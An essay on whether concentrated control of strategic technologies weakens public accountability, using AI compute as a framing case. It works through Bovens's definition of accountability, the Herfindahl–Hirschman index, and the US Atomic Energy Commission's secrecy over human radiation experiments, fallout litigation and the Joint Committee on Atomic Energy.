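# Concentrated Control of Strategic Technologies and Public Accountability: Nuclear Energy, Telephones, Electricity, Oil and AI Compute

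## What concentration and accountability mean, and three answers to the question

A strategic technology is one so important to a country's military strength or economic life that its government treats control of it as a matter of state. Nuclear energy, the telephone network, electric power and oil were all strategic technologies in the twentieth century. A few companies or officials came to hold much of the control over each, and people argued over whether they answered to anyone else for how they used it. People now have the same argument about AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likens compute to an engine and data to its fuel.

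Does concentrated control make those who hold it less answerable to the public, more answerable, or neither? People who disagree about this often mean different things by "accountability" and "concentration", so this section begins by defining both terms.

### Accountability

In ordinary political talk, "accountability" can mean honesty, openness, efficiency or good manners. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability exists in a given case. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. Consequences include fines,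 prison, a forced resignation, a veto or a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually has to leave enforcement to parliament.

An invented case shows why each part matters. One company runs the only ferry to an island, and the island's council grants its licence. One January the ferry misses half its sailings. If the company must report the missed sailings with its reasons, and councillors can question the manager and then fine the company or license another, the company is accountable to the council. Now remove one part at a time:

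- No forum: the company posts its log on a website, and nobody has the job of examining it.
- No information: councillors question the manager, but the log stays locked away and they cannot tell a storm from a staff shortage.
- No questioning: the manager sends a letter that blames the weather, and the council can only file it.
- No consequences: the council condemns the company, which carries on as before.
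- No identifiable actor: the company blames the agency that supplies the crew, the agency blames the bank that owns the boat, and the councillors do not know whom to fine.

Bovens calls the last of these the problem of many hands. The website without a reader is an example of transparency, which he treats as only a precondition of accountability. He also distinguishes accountability from control. A government that orders a company to do something has power over it, but has not made anyone explain anything. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes being held to account from providing information as a courtesy. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, divides the relationship into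 the same steps of explanation, questioning and consequences.

Bovens had European officials in mind, and his scheme fits private companies less well. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and each is accountable to whoever delegated the power. The public delegated no power to a company that built a telephone network with its investors' money, and the company's managers answer to shareholders by default. For them to answer to the public as well, a statute, licence or contract has to require it, or the press and customers have to pressure them into it.

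Whether the public can hold an agency to account also depends on who sits in the forum. Nine legislators who meet behind closed doors, read every file and can cut a budget fully meet the definition of a forum. But voters cannot judge the agency or the nine legislators, because they never learn what the legislators knew and let pass. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme from 1947, answered to a committee of Congress for much that the law kept from everyone else. Bovens distinguishes a constitutional perspective, which asks whether an arrangement curbs the abuse of power, from a democratic one, which asks whether it lets citizens, through the bodies they elect, monitor the executive and change what it does. He suggests that the European Union's specialised agencies may do better on the constitutional test than on the democratic one, since a court, an ombudsman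 and an anti-fraud office monitor them but their link to any elected body is very indirect. Accountability to an inner circle can prevent serious abuse, but evidence of it does not establish accountability to the public.

### Four kinds of concentration

A resource can be in few hands in at least four ways:

- Ownership: few actors have title to it and take the profit.
- Operation: few actors run it from day to day and can switch it off.
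- Knowledge: few actors understand what it does and what harm it could do.
- Legal authority: few actors may lawfully permit, forbid or command its use.

Ownership, physical custody and legal authority can be concentrated to different degrees. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, would let people and organisations keep ownership of their AI chips, but they would have to house the chips in facilities that meet monitoring and security requirements. Even clusters with less computing power than 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move into a manageable number of such sites. Ownership would stay as dispersed as before, but physical custody would become far more concentrated, and presumably so would the legal authority to decide how the chips may be used.

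Of the four, concentrated knowledge probably does the most direct damage to accountability, because it removes one of the parts in the ferry example outright. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the organisations that control compute also set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated. A regulator who cannot run large tests must then rely on the company's own account of its systems. Concentrated ownership does not have this immediate effect, since a sole owner with open books may be quite easy to question.

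For ownership and operation there is a standard measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which American competition authorities use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the holders:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Suppose four companies own all the AI chips in a country, with shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 100 + 100 = 3,600. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, so the largest company contributes more than two thirds of the total. A single owner would give 10,000, and a very large number of small owners would give a figure near zero. Since $n$ equal companies give 10,000 divided by $n$, a score of 3,600 is equivalent to about 2.8 equal companies. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), generally considers a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated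 and one above 1,800 highly concentrated. Those thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, later confirmed as the framework for the commission's own reviews.

The HHI depends on which kind of concentration is being measured. Suppose twenty companies each own 5 per cent of the chips. By ownership the HHI is 20 × 25 = 500, which is low. If eighteen of them hire the same contractor to run their machines and the other two run their own, the shares by operation are 90, 5 and 5, and the index is 8,150. Anyone who reports a single HHI for "AI compute" therefore has to say whether it counts owners or operators. Knowledge and legal authority have no obvious percentage shares. The thresholds are also only rules of thumb about market power. A score above 1,800 may warn of high prices, but it doesn't show who can question or punish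 the companies.

### Three answers

One answer is that concentration weakens accountability. The American political theorist Langdon Winner made a well-known argument of this kind in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of authority, while others are strongly compatible with one. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which he considered so lethal that any society that has it must keep it under a strict, central chain of command, however democratic the rest of its politics. He also discussed the prospect that the nuclear power industry would recycle plutonium, which can be used in bombs, as reactor fuel. He argued that growing stocks of plutonium would increase the fear of theft, and that this fear would increase the pressure to loosen the ordinary checks of courts and legislatures in favour of a stronger central authority.

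*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, applies Winner's reasoning to large AI models. These models need a group of people, here the big technology companies, to control enormous amounts of data, infrastructure and energy, and nearly every start-up and research laboratory then depends on those companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) says that public institutions and governments depend on them too. This dependence makes consequences in particular harder to impose. The island council can threaten to cancel the ferry's licence, but if there is no other ferry, carrying out the threat would strand the islanders.

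Winner's argument has a gap, though, which he partly saw. A chain of command inside a technology need not spread to the politics around it, and he thought democracies should work to stop it from spreading. A strict chain of command can even help a forum, since it makes clear who gave the order. If a technology needs central authority, that authority escapes accountability only when something else is also present, such as secrecy or the dependence just described. Whether that usually happens has to be learned from history, because the technology's design cannot settle it.

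The opposite answer is that concentration makes oversight possible, because there are few actors to watch. It belongs to the public-utility tradition, whose supporters accept a monopoly over a necessary service if a public commission supervises its prices and duties. American telephone regulation developed on this basis. A single supplier has one set of accounts and one management to summon, which reduces the problem of many hands. Sastry and colleagues make a modern version of this case, arguing that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms because large clusters are detectable, suppliers can exclude users from physical chips, computing power is easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate chip design and manufacture. (Concentration among chip makers is separate from concentration among the chips' owners and operators.) *Mechanisms to Verify International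 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and recommends centralising compute, where politically feasible, so that fewer countries and data-centre operators need to take part in verification.

All of this mainly concerns information. It shows that a forum could find the actor and see roughly what the actor has, but not that the forum will be independent enough to ask hard questions or strong enough to act on the answers. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

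A third position is that the outcome depends on institutional design. The same degree of concentration can go with strong accountability or with none, depending on who may demand records, who sits in the forum and what penalties it can realistically use. Sastry and colleagues lean this way when they write that subtle details of design could decide whether a compute policy does good or harm on balance. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* also leans this way, holding that concentrated power is most problematic when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain review. Understanding and review are close to parts of Bovens's definition. Changing provider differs because it lets customers penalize a company without any forum, an option they lose under a monopoly.

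This is the easiest position to agree with, but it deserves some suspicion because people can call the design bad after any failure and good after any success. To be testable, the claim must specify in advance which design features matter. It must also account for the possibility that a sufficiently powerful company may help write the rules, in which case the design is partly a result of concentration and cannot serve as an independent explanation.

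The three positions lead to different predictions. If concentration itself weakens accountability, then among industries with similar institutions, the more concentrated ones should be less accountable. If having fewer organizations to oversee makes oversight easier, the more concentrated ones should be more accountable. If accountability depends on how institutions are designed, then equally concentrated industries should differ widely in accountability, and changing the institutions should change accountability even if ownership stays the same. The results could also be mixed, since concentrated ownership might help a regulator while concentrated knowledge leaves the same regulator unable to do its job.

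### The selection problem

Collecting famous scandals in which a powerful agency or company hid something terrible, and looking for what they share, is a poor way to test these predictions. The scandals will very likely share concentrated control, but that proves almost nothing. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why with a worked example.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the belief that repressing labour helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while keeping workers under tight control. Geddes scored developing countries on repression, from 1, where unions were free and strikes were legal and reasonably common, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly under government control, strikes were next to impossible, or violence against workers was very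 severe. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, the more repressive ones did grow faster, and differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow-growing countries, the figure fell to 7 per cent and the relationship became slightly negative, as many stagnant countries had repressed their workers just as hard. She added that so simple a test could not disprove the theory, but only remove the evidence that had seemed to support it.

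If six of ten industries under concentrated control escaped accountability, and six of ten under dispersed control did too, concentration would make no difference. But a historian who wrote only about the six concentrated industries that escaped would find concentration in every case.

The East Asian result shows that a way of choosing cases can mislead even when it seems harmless. Those scholars chose by region, and the region happened to grow unusually fast. Choosing only military or strategic industries of the Cold War could mislead in the same way, because governments of the period kept secrets for military reasons however many companies held the technology.

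The historical record is also a selected sample. Geddes points out that if a sixteenth-century military innovation had decided which states survived, a sample of eighteenth-century states would contain only states that had adopted it. Secrecy has a similar effect, because historians know only about the hidden abuses that somebody eventually exposed. The dull files of regulators who prevented a scandal are also missing, or at least unread. The missing abuses make concentrated power look better than it was, the missing successes make it look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

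To avoid selection bias, researchers need cases in which concentrated control came with effective oversight, and cases in which control was dispersed and nobody answered for the harm. Where many comparable countries or companies exist, they need samples chosen without regard to the outcome. David Collier and James Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, maintain that selection bias should concern even researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their cases, though they also find that warnings about it have sometimes involved misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome a study tries to explain. Here that outcome is whether a forum could obtain an account and act on it. Whether the technology caused harm is a separate question, because a well-supervised industry can still have accidents and an unsupervised one can avoid them by luck.

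A single case can still show how a forum lost access to information or the courage to demand answers, which a correlation cannot show. It is most useful when something changed partway through. If an organisation held the same technology before and after a new law, but began to answer questions only afterwards, its degree of control cannot by itself explain the earlier silence.

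## Secrecy at the US Atomic Energy Commission

In its early years the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held all four kinds of concentrated control at once. It owned the plants that made bomb material, hired contractors to run them under its own inspectors, granted security clearances to the people who understood the work, and decided what anyone could lawfully publish about it. Its power over information did the most damage to accountability. Half a century later investigators opened many of the agency's files, so readers can trace that damage in individual documents.

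### What Congress gave the Commission

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act* on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb programme, on 1 January 1947. Five commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, ran the agency. Congress made it the exclusive owner of every plant for producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), apart from research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC also owned the material itself. Hospitals and laboratories could hold some with permission, but no private person could own it.

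Except in emergencies, the AEC could not employ anyone until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty. Contractors had to agree in writing not to give secret data to anyone the AEC had not cleared after a similar report. The people best placed to notice harm therefore needed the agency's continuing approval to do their jobs.

Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, and it stayed secret unless the AEC determined that publication would not harm the common defence and security. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the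 United States or help a foreign country faced up to twenty years in prison, or death if a jury recommended it and the purpose was to injure the United States. A scientist who told a rancher about fallout would probably not have met that test, but he would have had to consider the risk to his security clearance.

The first draft of the law, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. The final definition of restricted information covered nearly everything about atomic energy. But Congress also told the AEC to permit and encourage the spread of scientific information, and the definition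 didn't mention health. The AEC itself decided questions such as whether a doctor's report on plutonium in a patient's body counted as data on weapons or their materials.

In the AEC's first decade, secrecy made it hard for people to recognize harm from bomb tests, check what the agency told them, and prove their case in court. A rancher whose sheep sickened after a test might blame the pasture and never complain if nobody had told him that the cloud had passed over his land. If he suspected fallout and asked about it, the people who had taken the measurements worked for the AEC, and he had no other readings to check their answer against. If he sued, he had to show that radiation had probably killed the animals, and the best evidence was in the AEC's files. A failure at one stage made the next harder, because a lawyer could request only documents that he had some reason to think existed.

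### The memorandum of 17 April 1947

The first cases concerned hospital patients whom doctors attached to the Manhattan Project had injected with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in January 1994, reconstructed what officials then did with the results.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients given plutonium. He thought it revealed nothing beyond what the existing declassification guide allowed. On 28 February 1947 an AEC declassification officer overruled him. The officer called the report "the most dangerous" because it described experiments on people in a coldly scientific manner and might expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit". In March the chief of the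 AEC's medical division agreed with the public relations staff that release would be unwise, chiefly for medical-legal reasons. In July the directors of the biology and health divisions at Argonne National Laboratory, one of whom had helped write the report, advised that publication would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, saying the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

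On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. sent a memorandum headed "Medical Experiments on Humans" to H. A. Fidler, an AEC official at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He asked the agency to classify as "secret", and not release, any document that referred to such experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). *U.S. AEC document*, by the blogger Valtin (2012), reproduces a transcript of the memorandum from the National Security Archive's website. In it, Haywood adds that the general manager had prohibited further work of this kind, and he exempts documents on the treatment of patients with radioactive materials. The transcript contains nothing about a foreign power or a weapon.

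Fidler's staff at first applied the order broadly, even to routine checks on plant workers and to accidents in which plutonium had entered someone's body. ACHRE found a May 1947 note in which Fidler recorded that another officer, Colonel Cooney, read the order more narrowly, as requiring secrecy only for experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a human body. Officials from public relations and from the Insurance Branch, which handled claims against the AEC, still reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949. In one review, the Insurance Branch remarked that a study might prompt former employees to consider making claims, though it did not predict unjustified damage to the agency.

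In these same months the AEC wrote fairly demanding rules for new experiments. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote in April 1947 that research on patients should offer some prospect of helping them, and that two doctors should certify in writing that the patient understood and was willing. In November he asked for "informed consent in writing". But he used the same conditions to decide which old experiments the agency could declassify. The seventeen plutonium injections given before his letters met neither condition, as ACHRE points out, so the reports on them had to stay secret. The rule therefore kept secret the experiments that people had most reason to ask about. A fuller report on the injections, finished in 1950, became a basis for plutonium safety procedures but was not available to the public until 1971.

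### What the Advisory Committee found

ACHRE had fourteen members, including experts in medicine, ethics, history and law. Its 925-page report, dated October 1995, covers the years 1944 to 1974. During that period, the government sponsored thousands of radiation experiments on people and several hundred deliberate releases of radiation, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The committee assumed that governments need some secrets, so it asked whether the rules on secrecy were clear, known to everyone and reasonable, and whether officials followed them.

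The AEC did badly on the first and last of those questions. Its officials said publicly that secrecy should go no further than national security required, but privately they cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for it. ACHRE concluded that some secrecy was justified in many cases, particularly where experiments or releases were tied to weapons design and testing. Even in those cases, officials gave little thought to when the need for secrecy would end, and often did not make sure that anyone kept the records that people exposed to radiation would later want. Other files showed little besides concern for reputation. In the early 1950s the AEC collected human tissue to measure fallout, and used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. The committee found explicit worries about public relations in the papers on tissue sampling. It had more trouble finding a security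 reason from the time, and in 1995 the surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one. Deseret News reported that papers released by the committee also showed that government doctors had not told workers at Oak Ridge that radiation had probably caused their illnesses.

The committee gave the AEC credit as well. Senior medical officials understood from the beginning that secrecy had costs and argued for limits on it, and from about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects. Doctors had published many of the experiments in medical journals, and some had reached the popular press. In May 1955 an advisory committee reported that less than 5 per cent of the AEC's medical programme had a security classification. (Two months earlier a leading adviser to the agency had told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had still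 not reached the medical profession. ACHRE prints both statements in a single note.)

I count this change as evidence against the simplest version of the claim that concentration causes secrecy. The AEC owned just as much in 1950 as in 1947, yet it had become considerably more open about medical research. A 1951 executive order then limited classification stamps to matters of national security. Neither change guaranteed openness, since officials could leave a report unclassified and still ask those who had it to keep it from the press.

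ACHRE's evidence has gaps. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's files, could find only fragments of the records of the Insurance and Declassification Branches, the two offices that reviewed human research before release. Staff had purged the files of the AEC's Intelligence Division in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The committee warns against inferring a cover-up, because agencies routinely destroy old records and most of the losses probably happened that way. The surviving papers are enough to prove that officials used reputation as a reason for secrecy, but not to establish how often. They also leave motives partly unclear, because some officials may have sincerely believed that damage to public opinion harmed national security.

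Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material as tracers, and AIP reports that the committee thought they probably hurt nobody. The committee thought the distrust caused by the secrecy was probably a more serious legacy than any physical harm.

### Fallout in court

Sheep owners brought the AEC's secrecy before a judge. In the spring of 1953, the AEC held nuclear tests at its Nevada Proving Ground, northwest of Las Vegas. Ranchers from around Cedar City, Utah, were grazing sheep in the region, and many of the animals died. Seven agencies took part in the first investigation. Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015) describes a main report by Melvin Holmes and three separate reports by other investigators, who pointed more prominently to radiation as the likely cause. The AEC immediately classified all of these reports and gave none to the ranchers or the county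 authorities. It was also reluctant to pay for the animals because doing so would set a precedent for every later fallout claim.

The ranchers sued in 1955. A local newspaper article, *Local Sheep Raisers File Suit With Govt. for Loss*, reported five suits totaling $176,964, and the number later rose to seven, totaling $226,309. According to a 1955 ruling in *Bulloch v. United States*, the ranchers sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for the negligence of its employees.

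Before the trial, the government had to answer written questions, including whether any of the sheep examined had shown abnormal radioactivity. It answered "No", which Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) calls a lie. At the trial in Salt Lake City in September 1956, the government's lawyers blamed poor grazing. The judge, A. Sherman Christensen, asked whether Thompsett, a veterinarian who had written one of the classified reports, would testify. The ranchers' lawyer, Dan Bushnell, replied that he had not called him. Secrecy explains this only in part, because Bushnell knew who Thompsett was, but a lawyer takes a considerable risk in calling a witness whose written findings the other side has kept classified. On 26 October 1956, in *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen ruled for the government because the ranchers had not proved that fallout killed their animals.

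The files began to become public in the late 1970s, and in 1980 a House subcommittee concluded that the government had lied about the dangers of fallout from the tests. The ranchers went back to court. On 4 August 1982, the same judge who had heard their case in 1956 found that the government had committed a fraud on his court that year. He withdrew his judgments and ordered a new trial over the 4,390 sheep, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported. Judges rarely review missing evidence years later and set aside their own decisions.

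The new trial never took place. A federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, reversed Christensen's order in 1983. The full court reached the same result in 1985, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1986. The appeals judges held that "fraud on the court" means an attack on the judicial process itself, such as bribing a judge, and that false statements and withheld evidence between the parties do not normally qualify. This rule prevents losing parties from reopening old judgments indefinitely. But because ordinary objections to a judgment have short time limits, the rule can also protect a party that conceals evidence until those limits have passed.

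None of this establishes whether fallout killed the sheep. The ranchers never had a fair trial with all the reports disclosed, though they might have lost one.

In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs blamed fallout from nuclear tests for cancers and deaths, and the court tried 24 of their claims as test cases. On 10 May 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins held that the government had been negligent in monitoring the fallout and in warning people about it. He found for the plaintiffs in ten of the 24 cases and awarded about $2.66 million. The Tenth Circuit reversed his decision in April 1987. It held that the choices about what to tell the public near the test site were "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement about policy. The Federal Tort Claims Act exempts the government from liability for such decisions, even when officials abuse their discretion. The judges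 expressed sympathy for the victims and left the remedy to Congress. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 1988.

The plaintiffs in *Allen* lost because the law did not allow the court to make the government pay, rather than because of secrecy. They had many of the documents and persuaded a judge who examined the government's conduct. On Bovens's definition, they had obtained an account and a judgement but no consequences. Both the ranchers and the cancer patients needed the files opened, but that would not have been enough for either group without a change in the law.

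### Payment without proof

Congress made that change with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 15 October 1990. The act offered $50,000 to people who had lived in listed counties downwind of the Nevada site during the tests and later developed any of the listed cancers or other diseases, and $100,000 to uranium miners with certain lung diseases. It also included an apology on behalf of the nation.

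Applicants had to prove residence and a diagnosis, but not that radiation had caused their illness. This removed the obstacle that had defeated the ranchers. Openness alone could not have removed it, because doctors generally cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from one with another cause. Early measurements, honestly published, would still have helped by showing who had received a large dose and by letting people avoid some of the exposure, which a payment in old age cannot undo.

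Congress extended the act once, then let it lapse in June 2024. By then the Department of Justice had approved more than $2.6 billion in payments. Congress renewed it in the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The new version pays $100,000 to downwind residents, covers more places, including New Mexico, and requires applicants to file by the end of 2027.

People near the Nevada site waited 39 years from the start of testing in January 1951 for the first law that promised them payment. People in New Mexico, where the Army exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, waited twelve days short of 80 years. The sheep owners spent more than thirty years in and out of court and received nothing, and the 1990 act does not cover livestock. I think secrecy explains only part of the delay. The files on fallout were largely open by 1980, so the public lacked the main documents for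 perhaps three quarters of the 39 years. Lawsuits and legislation took up the rest.

### Did the secrets protect anything?

The best argument for nuclear secrecy predates any law on the subject. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Europe, began urging colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish research on nuclear fission that Germany might use. By 1940 American scientists were voluntarily withholding papers. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes one of these as especially important. The reactors then envisaged needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the withheld paper indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would do this very well. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Had they read the American result, their programme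 might have gone quite differently.

The wartime case for secrecy is plausible, though it can't be tested, and the stakes were extremely high. The case is weaker after 1945. Soviet spies obtained much of what the secrecy was supposed to protect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Secrecy may have slowed other countries, but Szilard said it slowed the Americans too. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that barriers between research groups had deprived the United States of a chance of having bombs before the invasion of Europe. Some of those in charge also had another reason to value secrecy. Kenneth Nichols, who had been deputy to the Manhattan Project's commander, recalled saying in 1950 that a high degree of secrecy was essential to avoid interference with a command of that kind.

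The graphite result could show a rival how to build something. I can't find anything comparable in the papers that the AEC withheld from patients and ranchers. Friedell thought the plutonium report stayed within the agency's own guide, and the Argonne directors saw no harm to the country in releasing it. The objection to releasing it was about lawsuits and publicity. The sheep reports are a harder case, because a laboratory can learn something about a weapon's design from the exact mix of radioactive elements in its fallout. That could justify withholding a detailed analysis, but not withholding a veterinarian's opinion that radiation had probably injured an animal, still less giving a court a false answer. The AEC could have removed the sensitive figures and released the rest.

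Defenders of the AEC have a better reply: public opinion was itself a matter of security. If news of dead sheep and injected patients had led voters to stop the tests, the United States would have fallen behind the Soviet Union just as if a spy had stolen a design. ACHRE accepts that some officials may have thought this way, and the fear was not absurd in 1953. But by this reasoning, an agency could hide any harm a weapon causes from the people who suffer it because they might object, and the more strongly they would object, the stronger the case for hiding it. Voters don't need to know a bomb's design to decide whether the country should test bombs, but they do need to know about the injuries. Hiding the injuries takes that decision away from them, even if a closed committee of Congress has seen the file.

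Security did not require keeping the people directly at risk uninformed. Telling a patient that an injection is radioactive and will not help him does not reveal how to build a bomb. According to AIP, the committee found that in the experiments closest to national security, security concerns would apparently not have prevented doctors from obtaining basic voluntary consent.

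## An agency that promoted what it regulated, and the one committee that watched it

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld files from patients, ranchers and a federal judge, but it had no legal right to withhold them from the eighteen members of Congress on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The 1946 law that created the AEC also created the committee to oversee it, and until about 1970 hardly anyone else in Congress had much say in nuclear policy. The committee could get almost anything it wanted from the agency, but it mostly wanted more reactors to be built, and sooner.

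### Eighteen people with access

Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Joint committees of Congress normally study and advise. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 paper *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, this was the only permanent one in modern times that could also write legislation. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy had to go to it. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", including about restricted data, and in 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Department of Defense for its nuclear work. The committee employed about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees ten.

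An ordinary bill goes through separate House and Senate committees, each of which can rewrite it, and a conference of members from both chambers settles the differences. The Joint Committee sent the same report to both chambers, and its own members made up the conference on the few occasions when the chambers passed different versions. From 1951 the committee also had a form of veto. The AEC had to submit certain decisions to it and wait before acting (thirty days, for example, before exchanging restricted data with another country), which gave Congress time to block them. The committee often got its way without using this power, because the AEC consulted it so closely.

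By Bovens's definition of accountability, few forums have been stronger than the committee, and its members could make serious trouble for the agency's leaders. Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953, withheld some information from the committee, saying he owed President Eisenhower confidential advice. After years of conflict with the committee, he turned down another term. Its members agreed to his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

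The rest of Congress saw very little of this, and voters saw even less. Senator Stuart Symington had sat on the Armed Services Committee for many years, but he did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had, or where it kept them, until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal observed that it settled many important questions by negotiating with the executive, without public discussion or a debate in Congress. The House and Senate then received one finished proposal instead of a choice between several. Green and Rosenthal concluded that the committee was largely exempt from direct accountability to Congress.

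The committee also worked very closely with the agency. Craig Hosmer, one of its members, complained in 1960 that nobody was quite sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. The arrangement let members influence decisions before they were made, when influence mattered most, but members would be judging their own work if a decision turned out badly.

### The dual mandate

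In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could build and run reactors. The new law told the AEC to go on making weapons, to encourage a commercial nuclear industry, and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. The last two duties made up its dual mandate. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the urgency behind the law mostly to the Cold War, since officials feared that the Soviet Union or even Britain would be first to develop civilian nuclear power. (Both authors were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work.)

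The AEC had to persuade companies to build reactors because it could not order them to, and every safety requirement it added made reactors more expensive and slower to build. The Joint Committee increased the pressure. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore Sr., sponsored a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which Congress narrowly defeated. The committee could try again if private industry did not produce results.

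AEC officials cared about safety, partly because they knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. But nobody had run large power reactors for long, so many safety questions came down to judgement. According to Walker and Wellock, officials found it easier to assume that someone would eventually answer those questions than that companies would build reactors. The agency therefore licensed reactors in two steps. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" of safety, but it had to resolve the remaining doubts before it could load fuel. This was sensible for a new technology, though it meant that the AEC would face the hardest questions after the company had spent most of the money.

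The agency soon used this discretion in the case of a reactor in Michigan. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a complex type of reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

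That June, Strauss defended his budget before the House Appropriations Committee, whose chairman doubted that the utilities meant to build anything. Strauss replied that they would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, told the same committee about the expert panel's doubts. The Joint Committee was furious, because the AEC had never officially given it the panel's report. The agency then offered members a copy if they would keep it confidential, which they refused to do, and it did not give the governor of Michigan a copy at all.

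On 2 August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted to his colleagues that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do". He thought the questions would very probably be resolved, and that waiting might delay an important programme. The utilities finished the reactor, Fermi 1. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted. The accident supports the panel's worry, but nobody was hurt, which gives some support to Vance's confidence.

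Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, asked his staff whether one agency should promote nuclear power and another regulate it. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff a second agency. They suggested instead that Congress make the expert panel permanent, publish its reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three ideas, but Anderson attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, and they became law in 1957.

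This counts in the Joint Committee's favor, since it forced the AEC to disclose more than the agency wished. But the committee acted only after the AEC had withheld information from the committee's own members. The public learned of the problem because two commissioners had talked about it before the Appropriations Committee, the one part of Congress that the Joint Committee had never managed to shut out.

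### What an accident would cost

Anderson's bill, the Price–Anderson Act, dealt with insurance. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor. This was far more than they offered any other American industry, but too little to cover a very serious accident. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that without government help his company would stop work on a plant it was building for Commonwealth Edison.

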